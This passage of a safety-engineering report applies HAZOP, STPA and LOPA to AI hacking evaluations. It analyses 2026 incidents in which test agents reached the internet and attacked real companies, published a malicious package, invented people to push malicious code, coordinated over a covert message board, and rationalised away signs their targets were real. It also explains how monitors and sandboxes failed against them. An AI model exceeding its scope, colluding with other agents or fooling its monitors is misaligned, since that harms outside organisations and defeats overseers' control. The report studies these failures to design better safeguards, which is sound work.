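Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete as a list of the ways a command can be unsafe, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make it unsafe. An unsafe control action has five parts, shown here for two commands in the invented test.

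| Part | A late pause | A premature start |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls | The person on duty | The partner's engineer |
| What is wrong | Gives the command too late | Gives the command |
| Command | Pause the run | Start the batch |
| Context | After the agent has contacted a machine outside the scope | While the set-up connection to the internet is open |
| Hazard | The agent can act on systems outside the scope | The agent can act on systems outside the scope |

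The context is essential, because a command that is always unsafe would not be included in the design. The analysts record an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it already exists, since the safeguard may not work.

**Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** Analysts call these explanations loss scenarios. The pause might come too late for any of these reasons:

- The monitoring program reads the log only after the run has ended.
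- The alert names the courier company. The person on duty knows this as the fictional target and assumes that the alert is a false alarm.
- The person recognises the problem but has no way to pause the run except by telephoning the partner's engineer, who is asleep.

The HAZOP worksheet listed the courier company's name because it could mislead the agent, but here it misleads the person who is supposed to stop the agent. The HAZOP team might have found this under "NO response to an alert", but STPA leads to it more directly because analysts must ask what each controller believes and how that belief could be wrong.

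The fourth step also covers commands that are given correctly but do not have the intended effect. For example, the person on duty might pause the run in time, but the pause might stop only the model and not the programs it has already started.

The premature start happens because the screen reports that set-up has finished once the engineer has told the system to close the set-up connection, whether or not the connection actually closed. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that an earlier command worked, especially when nothing reports back. The remedy, which the HAZOP team also recommended, is to test the connection from inside the environment and show the engineer the result.

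To complete the constraint on pausing, the analysts have to decide how long a pause can be delayed. At one command every ten seconds, an agent can run 90 commands in the permitted 15 minutes. This suggests that a person is too slow to pause the run, and that a program should pause it at once and let a person decide whether to resume it.

### What each method finds

Both methods lead to the open connection and the late alert, but they differ on other problems.

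| Problem | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise has no solution | NO, applied to the solution | Found if the analysts list misleading results as a loss and include whoever checks the exercise |
| Runs affect one another | AS WELL AS, applied to the shared service | Easy to miss, because no run controls another |
| The practice machine holds real passwords | AS WELL AS, applied to the machine's contents | Easy to miss, because no command puts them there during the test |
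| The person on duty misreads an alert | Possible under NO response | Found by asking what the person believes |
| The 15-minute limit is too long | Not a deviation | Found by asking what "too late" means |
| The pause leaves programs running | Possible if the team applies PART OF to the pause | Found by asking whether the command has its intended effect |

Other analysts could fill in this table differently, but the pattern follows from how the two methods work. A HAZOP team works through the parts of the environment and asks what each contains and connects to, while STPA analysts work through commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. A store that two runs happen to share is a similar relationship. Analysts can include it in the control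 structure if they think of it, but STPA does not lead them to it as directly as HAZOP does.

Teikari gives a minimum team of four for HAZOP and one for STPA, but rates the required expertise in the method as medium for HAZOP and high for STPA. Only the leader of a HAZOP needs to know the method well, so it may suit a laboratory whose engineers know their test environment but have never done a hazard analysis.

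### What researchers have done with STPA

Published applications of STPA to AI mostly concern the use of AI systems, not tests of them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius studied an agent of unknown trustworthiness that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. One unsafe control action was shutting the system down too late after the company detected an attempted leak. In the loss scenario, staff under commercial pressure decide to finish an important piece of work first, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. A HAZOP of the company's network would probably not have produced this scenario, because no connection or machine deviates from its design intent.

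Carlucci and colleagues found a similar delay problem in their study of internal coding agents. In one of the unsafe control actions they identified, the oversight team ends an agent's run only after it has produced harmful output. They traced this to slow decisions or slow feedback, not to a broken component. They also applied a related method to AI companies' published safety frameworks and current regulation, and found that these named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with the corresponding authority to restrict it.

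Doshi and colleagues went further and used STPA to derive rules that software outside the agent could enforce. In the calendar example, one rule would stop the agent from emailing private details to people who should not see them. They checked a formal model of the design and found that the rules blocked the unsafe sequences but still let the agent reschedule meetings. They chose an agent with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. The invented evaluation falls in between because it gives a general-purpose agent a narrow task.

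Combinatorial explosion is a problem for STPA as well as HAZOP, and can produce more material than people can easily use. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified version of STPA to an AI tool that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the analysis. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, which is still at least five times the number that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

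Using a model to do the analysis introduces its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool, with the language model and the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A laboratory that used such a tool on its test environment would have to review the tool as well.

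### Why they passed over HAZOP

The researchers give overlapping reasons for choosing STPA. Mylius argues that dividing a complex system into components misses what emerges when the components interact. Hong and colleagues wanted a method that works early in a design and covers people as well as technology. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional methods suit systems that are mostly deterministic and do not learn or develop new abilities. They add that STPA already deals with people, who, like AI systems, can be deceptive and hard to understand.

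These are good reasons to use STPA but weaker reasons to reject HAZOP. None of these researchers report doing a HAZOP of the same system, so their studies do not show what it would have missed. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have identified the same causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues say that they did not compare STPA with alternatives, and that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard. They also provide a table of AI-related prompts, which they call "guidewords", to help STPA analysts think of causes.

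Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP partly because it does not suit adversarial dynamics, but one of the three methods they chose has a similar weakness. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident, and they acknowledge that it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. They also expect different analysts using their methods to produce different sets of hazards, as HAZOP teams do.

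Outside AI, STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Teikari, writing in 2014, was favourable but noted how little experience with STPA came from people other than Leveson and her students. In one trial, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, had analysts apply several methods, including HAZOP, to a real nuclear plant design. Only STPA revealed the scenario behind an accident that, unknown to the analysts, had already happened at such a plant. This is impressive, but Teikari's source is an introductory guide to STPA. Another researcher applied STPA to a Canadian reactor's shutdown system that already had an FMEA and found additional hazards, none of them particularly significant.

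Later comparisons are more mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies that concluded STPA could cover the most important hazards of autonomous ships. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) examines all four for a car's automatic emergency brakes and discusses combining them. The method that finds the most hazards in a ship or a reactor may not be the best for a test environment, and nobody appears to have compared HAZOP and STPA in that setting.

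A laboratory can use both HAZOP and STPA. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* applies HAZOP and then STPA to a driverless bus, and the same order would work well for the invented evaluation. The HAZOP would give the laboratory and its partner an agreed diagram of the environment and lead them to correct faults such as the store's internet connection. The STPA could then concentrate on the few commands that start, pause and end a run.

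## Would such a review have caught the incidents of 2026?

To prevent one of the 2026 incidents, a HAZOP team would have had to raise the right deviation, judge it serious, and get someone to act on it before the test began. Taylor predicted accidents that nobody prevented, so raising the deviation is not enough. For each incident, it therefore matters both which deviation would have revealed the problem and whether a team would have acted on it.

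### One open connection, four laboratories

The company Irregular builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached the internet from its test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular attributes the breaches by all four developers' models to one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

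Anthropic has published the most detail. It told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but the internet connection was open. None of its instructions listed the systems in scope. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Trouble in the exercise | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into outside systems |
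| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It had difficulty reaching the practice target, whose fictional name matched a real company's web address | Attacked the real company, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it |
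| Internal research model | It could not reach the practice target | Scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped on realising that the company was real |

In a similar case, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), the model exploited a basic weakness and made no sophisticated escape from the sandbox.

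Meta has released less information. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the Muse Spark model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective, but a search did not find one.

Google was the last to confirm its incidents, in September. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during an exercise whose fictional company again shared a name with a real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

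The open connection corresponds to the simplest row of the invented worksheet, "MORE traffic than none". A team would very probably have raised it, since "no internet access" is about as precise as a design intent can be. But the team might then have written "the partner isolates the environment" in the safeguards column without checking. The team's documents would presumably have described an isolated environment too, so the study would have caught the fault only if it had ended with someone trying the connection from inside.

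The check would have taken little effort. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Irregular's chief executive said nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that the company corrected the problem the same day. Yet Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until July. Since Irregular describes a single issue, a connection test by any one of the four laboratories might have protected the other three.

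A joint meeting could have exposed the problem even earlier. Irregular has said that the Gemini model was not supposed to get online. But a source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and Sabin describes the evaluations as typically internet-enabled. If some of the people involved expected a connection and others expected none, they had no shared design intent against which to identify deviations. With staff from both companies present, the misunderstanding might have surfaced when the designer explained the intent, before the team reached its first guide word.

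The name clash is an OTHER THAN deviation. A team that trusted the block on outside traffic would have rated it as trivial, but might still have fixed it, because looking up a name takes a minute. The clash occurred in tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether all three used the same exercise.

An unreachable target falls under the guide word NO. A team could easily have found this deviation but misjudged its consequence, because the obvious result is a wasted run and a score that is too low. Anthropic later built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The company reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in this exercise about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. A team with those numbers would have treated an unreachable target as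 a serious hazard, but Anthropic had never run such a test before the incidents.

The malicious package would have been harder to predict from guide words. A check for names that belonged to real organisations would have missed the danger, which was that nobody owned this name and the agent could claim it. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package under that name was the exercise's intended solution. A HAZOP might have produced the general deviation "the agent changes something on a public service", and the same block on outside traffic would have prevented the publication.

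### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, found three of the four incidents. It relied on an AI agent to look through the records and missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff came across these runs, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The gap in the first search would have been a problem for a HAZOP too, because a company cannot accurately diagram its tests without knowing which ones can reach the internet.

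Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim, saying it should not have relied on what the models said they had believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

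The evidence for the revision is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs after only about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but behaved much the same. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

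A clear statement of scope is one of the obvious remedies a HAZOP might recommend, but Anthropic's tests weaken the case for it. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that such a statement would have kept the models off the internet. It later inserted one into replays of the Mythos 5 run, near points where the model had taken harmful actions. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the statement was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The original run included almost 1,900 actions.

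That experiment is a severe test because the agent was already on a harmful course when it read the statement. Stating the scope at the beginning might have kept the agent from starting on that course. But, like a plant that relies on training alone, a team that added a sentence to the instructions and marked the hazard as resolved would have relied on a weak safeguard.

A team could have known part of this beforehand, because Anthropic had already published milder examples of both problems in the reports that accompany its models. In one, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for users' credentials, which was reason enough not to list the model's own caution as a safeguard.

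The revision does not affect the main remedy, because Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the incidents. METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. A search in early December 2026 found no published report from that investigation, so the explanation of the models' behaviour still rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

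### Unsolved tasks and an alarm at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents could download software packages from a shared internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, used them to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to look for solutions to their tasks. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

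Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. The agents had been leaving each other messages in the shared service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may just be very hard, since failure to solve a task does not prove it impossible. But the ExploitGym paper had said that a fraction of the tasks might be impossible. A HAZOP team applying NO to "a flag that it is possible to retrieve" could have found this by asking for a list of tasks that someone had solved.

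The team probably would not have acted for safety reasons. Unsolved tasks are often welcome in a benchmark because they leave room to measure better models, and an impossible one seems only to waste computing time. To see a hazard, the team would have had to expect an agent with no legitimate way forward to attack the environment instead. There was some evidence for this by 8 May, when an agent in a training run, whose task depended on inaccessible online files, tried to get internet access through the same shared service.

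OpenAI had several later warnings as well.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating in this way |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
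| 4–5 July | The shared service failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face |

In August, OpenAI researchers said that the agents had used the message board without the company's knowledge before the breach, according to Fortune. The company's later technical report, however, says that some staff had seen the messages, though not the people who most needed to know about them.

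The worksheet's row for "NO response to an alert" would not quite have covered the unheeded alarm, because someone at OpenAI did respond on 27 June and correctly identified the source of the activity. The response was OTHER THAN the one that safety required. The first break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. The automatic pause that the worksheet recommends for unanswered alerts would have made no difference, because someone had answered this one. As far as the technical report shows, the design intent lacked a rule about which findings end a test. A HAZOP team would probably have noticed the omission if it had asked exactly what the person on duty should do after each kind of alert.

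No team could have named flaws in the shared service that the service's developer did not know about. A HAZOP team can still record the general deviation "the service lets an agent reach the internet" and ask what would limit the damage. The service had an outside connection, which a drawing of the environment should have shown. Before the incident, a team might well have accepted a widely used commercial product as a good enough barrier.

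That was a much weaker assumption after 5 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of this service through a flaw they had found. It fixed the weaknesses it had discovered, but by 9 July, two days after testing resumed, an agent had reached the internet through other weaknesses. Under management of change, a team would have reviewed the repaired environment before the restart. The team would not have needed special foresight to ask whether there might be another flaw. A formal review perhaps had its best chance of success at this point in the episode, though a team under pressure to resume testing could have asked the question and accepted a reassuring answer.

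A HAZOP could have found that runs could affect each other, since OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them leave files in the service. The worksheet includes that deviation, but predicting how the agents would cooperate would have been much harder. They developed rules for addressing messages and settling conflicts, and they passed on stolen credentials, so that an agent in one run could start from what another had discovered.

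HAZOP examines a system one section at a time, while this behaviour arose across many runs that the designers considered separate. The behaviour also came partly from outside the evaluation. OpenAI found that some of its models had learned in training to use improvised channels, and the main model in the incident had been in training while the message board existed. A HAZOP study of the test environment would not normally cover the training process.

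A team can make cooperation between agents harder without foreseeing it. The worksheet recommends giving each run its own store to protect the results, and doing so would have removed this message board, whatever the agents used it for.

### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

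In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour.

A HAZOP team could not have identified the open connection as a deviation here, because it was part of the design. The review's usefulness would have depended on how precisely the team wrote the intent. With only "The agents have internet access", the team would have had few deviations to consider. If it had instead written "The agents can download tools from the internet", it could have applied the guide word REVERSE and considered data flowing outwards, with an agent uploading files, opening accounts and writing to strangers. The team would then have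 looked for a safeguard against this. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A HAZOP from the previous year might have recorded the same judgement. Management of change would treat a new model as an alteration and require another review.

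The figures support treating it that way. Only one of the ten runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have used Mythos 5. That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are rough, because agents in some runs reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. Even so, the same environment was far more dangerous with Mythos 5 than with the other models.

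Two remedies from the other incidents would not have been enough in AISI's case. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions already included a written scope, which identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. Separate stores would not have kept the agents apart, because one of them left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge.

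In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks this contributed, but some agents exceeded their scope even when they had everything they needed. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore worthwhile, but it would not prevent every such case.

AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs evaluations, and resumed most of its testing.

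### Which causes a HAZOP would find

The following table is a judgement about a competent team working before the incidents, with people from both the laboratory and any outside partner.

| Cause | What the HAZOP would have raised | Would the team have taken it seriously? |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausibly found** | | |
| Open path to the internet | MORE traffic than none | Yes, but only a test from inside would have shown that the path was open |
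| Fictional target with a real company's name | OTHER THAN the intended target | Perhaps, because checking is so cheap |
| Unreachable target or unsolvable task | NO target; NO solution | As a threat to the score, more than as a threat to outsiders |
| Unheeded alarm | NO response, or OTHER THAN the right one | Probably, if the team asked when a test has to stop |
| Permitted internet access used against outsiders | REVERSE flow of data | Only if each new model led to a new review |
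| **Found only in general form** | | |
| Unknown flaw in a trusted service | The service fails to contain the agent | More likely after 5 July than before |
| Package name that an agent could claim | The agent changes something on a public service | Not while the team trusted the block |
| **Probably missed** | | |
| Coordination among agents | A shared store, but not what agents would do with it | As a threat to the results |
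| An agent explaining away signs that its target is real | Little, because its reasoning has no normal value | Unlikely |

By this assessment, HAZOP is best at catching mistakes in how people set up a test and worst at catching what the agents themselves contributed. Removing the set-up mistakes would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which all depended on the open connection, but is much less certain to have prevented the one at OpenAI.

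### The hindsight objection

Anyone who fills in or scores a HAZOP worksheet now already knows what happened in the incidents. In January 2026, "NO reachable target" would have been one row among many, with nothing to mark it as the start of an attack on a real company.

The warnings at OpenAI look clearer now for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the people on call on 27 June had other alerts to deal with and did not know what this one would lead to.

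Some of the evidence predates the incidents. ExploitGym's creators had warned about impossible tasks, Anthropic had published examples of reckless behaviour, and AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it. A team could therefore have had the relevant facts, but it is unclear whether it would have put them together.

Four laboratories failed to notice the open connection. Under the National Academies' test, which compares similar sites, that is a reason not to judge any one of them too harshly. But all four had trusted the same partner, so this was closer to one oversight than to four separate ones.

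The publicity did not solve the problem. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, well after most of the disclosures, in which agents in another evaluator's tests probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data. An evaluator can know in general what can go wrong and still miss it in its own environment.

### A test without the answers

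A fair test would give HAZOP teams only what the designers had before the incidents. The laboratories and their partners would have to supply the network diagrams, the agents' instructions, the set-up procedures, the list of tasks that someone had solved, the agreements about who was responsible for what, and the on-call guidance. Organisers would remove the companies' names and anything written later. Teams could ask questions, but the answers could use only what people knew at the time.

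Suitable participants would be hard to find because the incidents are now so well known. HAZOP leaders from the chemical industry may not have followed them closely, but each team also needs people who understand AI agents, and those people have almost certainly heard about the open connection. The organisers could partly avoid this problem by using unpublished near misses. They could also include environments in which nothing went wrong, so that a team couldn't score well by writing "the internet connection is open" every time. METR's evaluations are possible candidates for these environments, since METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

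Other teams should review the same documents for the same number of hours, using a checklist, an open brainstorm or STPA. It would also be worth having one engineer test the connections from inside a rebuilt copy of each environment. If the engineer finds the open path in ten minutes, a laboratory should know that before it commits six people to a week of meetings.

Before the teams start, the organisers should write down what counts as finding each cause, including whether a general description is enough. The judges should not know which method produced which list. They should record how serious the team thought the problem was, whether its recommended action would have prevented the incident, and how many other recommendations it made, because a team that ranks the open connection sixtieth out of 200 has not helped the laboratory much.

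The test would need a fair number of teams. Suppose eight out of ten HAZOP teams find a particular cause, against four out of ten brainstorming teams. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Having each team review several environments would make the comparison more informative without many more people.

A laboratory could avoid the hindsight problem by testing HAZOP on evaluations it has not yet run. The team would complete its worksheet and seal a copy, and someone else would compare it with what happened during the test. Break-ins are too rare to be the only measure, given that Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. The comparison would have to include smaller departures from the design intent, such as practice machines that failed to start, unexpected connections, and unanswered alerts. If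 the laboratory acted on the worksheet before the test, some predicted deviations would never occur, so it would also need to record what its staff found when they carried out the actions.

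## Do protection layers hold against an agent that looks for a way round them?

The HAZOP of the invented evaluation produced a list of safeguards, including a block on outside traffic, a monitoring program and a person on duty. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is meant to show whether they are enough, but engineers developed it for hazards such as petrol, which does not look for another way out when a valve holds.

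This difference leads to an objection against using LOPA on AI tests:

1. LOPA multiplies the chances that individual safeguards fail.
2. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are random and independent.
3. A capable agent looks for the weakest safeguard and keeps trying.
4. The product therefore understates the risk.

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier argue that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries that adapt, because nobody can list all the possible events or put reliable probabilities on them. They recommend treating the model itself as a potential adversary.

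### Ten attempts at one boundary

Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 runs in the invented evaluation try to leave the scope. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone has misconfigured the block on outside traffic. All the runs use the same settings, so a misconfiguration would let outside traffic through in every run. If the block is configured correctly, it stops every attempt. The monitoring program misses 10 per cent of attempts and stops the rest.

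For a single attempt, LOPA gives the chance of an escape as:

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Over the whole campaign, the monitor has to catch all ten attempts. The chance that it does is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of at least one miss. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

0.05 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 per cent

A laboratory that gave the risk of the campaign as 0.5 per cent would understate it by a factor of 6.5. The mistake would be in how it used LOPA, not in the method. The formula starts with how often something challenges the safeguards, which here is ten times per campaign, so it gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 escapes per campaign. This is an average count, and it is higher than the 3.3 per cent chance of at least one escape because a campaign with an open block may have several.

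LOPA can therefore account for repeated attempts if the analyst counts them, but a laboratory does not know in advance how many there will be.

The laboratory can also reduce the risk by stopping the whole campaign, not just the one run, at the first alarm. An escape then requires the monitor to miss the first attempt, so the risk falls back to 0.5 per cent. With 40 runs at once, two attempts might overlap, but the risk would still be much lower.

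### Failures that are neither random nor independent

Many failures in chemical plants are not random either. Bridges and colleagues describe studies in which several companies compared two ways a pressure relief valve can fail to protect a plant. The relief valve itself failed on 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands. But the isolation valve next to it, which must be open for the relief valve to work, was shut by mistake 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. The committee writing the industry's guidance therefore set the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for this arrangement at 0.1, until a site could prove a lower error rate or install something more reliable.

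The block on outside traffic may well have the same weakness. Even if the software is excellent, the most likely cause of failure could still be a mistake by the person who sets it up. The block's PFD should account for both software faults and setup errors.

A misconfigured block is also what AIChE calls an unrevealed failure. Like a gauge that sticks while a tank is idle, it can go unnoticed until the risky period begins, so an analyst cannot lower the risk estimate just because the test lasts only eight days. Testing the block beforehand does lower the risk. If a connection test from inside the environment finds nine out of ten misconfigurations, the campaign's risk falls from 3.3 to about 0.33 per cent.

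The calculation so far has also assumed that the monitor's misses are independent of each other and of the state of the block. The table shows the results if they are not.

| How the monitor performs | Chance of at least one escape | Average escapes if the block is open |
|---|---|---|
| It misses 10% of attempts, independently | 3.3% | 1 |
| It has a 10% chance of missing all ten, and otherwise misses none | 0.5% | 1 |
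| It misses 10% of first attempts, and 5 percentage points more of each later one | 4.9% | 3.25 |
| It misses half of all attempts whenever the block is open | 5.0% | 5 |
| There is no monitor | 5.0% | 10 |

The second row describes a monitor that cannot recognise one particular method. Because all the runs use the same model and instructions, the agents may well all choose that method or all avoid it. This makes the chance of any escape lower than the 3.3 per cent estimate, but if an escape happens, it will happen in all ten runs. Stopping at the first alarm would not help, because the monitor would not raise one. The third row could describe agents that learn from one another's blocked attempts.

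In the fourth row, the monitor performs worse when the block fails, which is when the laboratory needs it. This can happen if the laboratory tells the monitor that the environment is offline. If the block is open by mistake, the monitor may then take a real website for a simulated one. The same false belief disables both safeguards, like the sensor that served both the gauge and the alarm. The monitor then does almost nothing to prevent a first escape, though it would still halve the number of escapes.

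The product for a single attempt understates the campaign's risk in every row except the second. Bridges and colleagues do not think LOPA should be stretched to cover such cases, and they require an event tree or a fault tree when the layers are not independent. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* uses both on a gas pipeline, on the grounds that assuming independence may be too optimistic and giving a partly dependent layer no credit is pessimistic. The table above is a very small event tree, because it treats the open and closed block as separate cases and uses the miss rate that applies in each.

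### How hard agents search

There is good evidence that some agents search persistently for ways round restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. OpenAI found that the longer it let its models work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the unauthorised message board. UK AISI reports that a model tried so persistently to cheat on a misconfigured, unsolvable hacking test that it set off a security alert.

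A more capable model does not necessarily try to get round its protection layers more often. In simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by crossing the sandbox boundary, Anthropic recorded attempts in 70 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59 per cent with Mythos 5, 15 per cent with Opus 5 and none with Mythos 5.1, which it describes as the most capable model in the set. The company warns that the exact rates depend on how it built the simulation. Still, how often a model tries depends on its abilities and also on its inclinations, which training can change.

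Models also react differently when a safeguard blocks them. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block, but it made only fairly simple changes, and the same safeguard caught them. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

Ability matters more when a barrier has a flaw that nobody knows about. Suppose an older model has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw on each attempt, and a newer model has a 20 per cent chance. Over ten attempts, the older model has a 10 per cent chance of finding it and the newer one has an 89 per cent chance. The barrier is the same for both models, so no single PFD can describe it. A relief valve's PFD also depends on its surroundings, but those rarely become 20 times harsher between tests.

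An agent can also defeat safeguards one at a time. LOPA assumes that an accident requires all the layers to fail on the same occasion. Suppose a system has two barriers, and an attempt gets past each of them 10 per cent of the time. If every attempt has to start from the beginning, the agent has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past both in ten attempts. But if it doesn't have to pass the first barrier again once it has done so, and gets ten tries at each, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing each barrier and a 42 per cent chance of passing both.

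OpenAI warns that agents can persist across tasks and build on one another's progress. Wiping the environment after every run forces each agent to start again, so it also strengthens the other safeguards, a benefit that listing it as one layer among several doesn't show.

### Monitors as protection layers

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment. It said it had needed several layers, including explicit boundaries in the instructions, a process for checking that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

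Anthropic has since built a live monitor that looks for aggressive probing of a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company's other safeguards gave uneven results.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
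|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking on released models | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Program that checks a coding agent's actions before they run | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads the record afterwards, including the agent's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, because the agent had described the harm |

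The classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, since one flag is enough to end a session. But a laboratory cannot use them in a hacking test because they would block the exercise itself.

The monitor that read the record afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor therefore classed the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the reasoning, and about half when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results. The same mistaken argument defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor, so they did not work as two separate layers.

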